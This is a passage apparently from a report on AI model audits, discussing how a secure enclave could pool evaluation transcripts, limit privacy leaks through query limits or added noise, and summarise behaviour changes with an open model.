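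Pooling transcripts should be easier in one respect, because the enclave would not need the developer's model. It would hold only transcripts, scoring rules and a statistical test, and could run entirely on open code. Using a proprietary language model as the judge would reintroduce code that only its owner can inspect. The auditors might also need the developer's permission, since contracts like OpenAI's cover a model's outputs wherever they are stored.

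An enclave's results can still leak private information. If the centre can ask repeated questions, it can compare the answers to learn about single prompts, so the auditors should limit the questions or have the enclave add noise to each total. The enclave also prevents anyone from browsing the transcripts for behaviour that no score covers. An open language model inside the enclave could read them all and describe what changed, but its description might quote the hazardous text. The auditors could restrict the model to a fixed list of labels, or let each site check the description before the enclave releases it.
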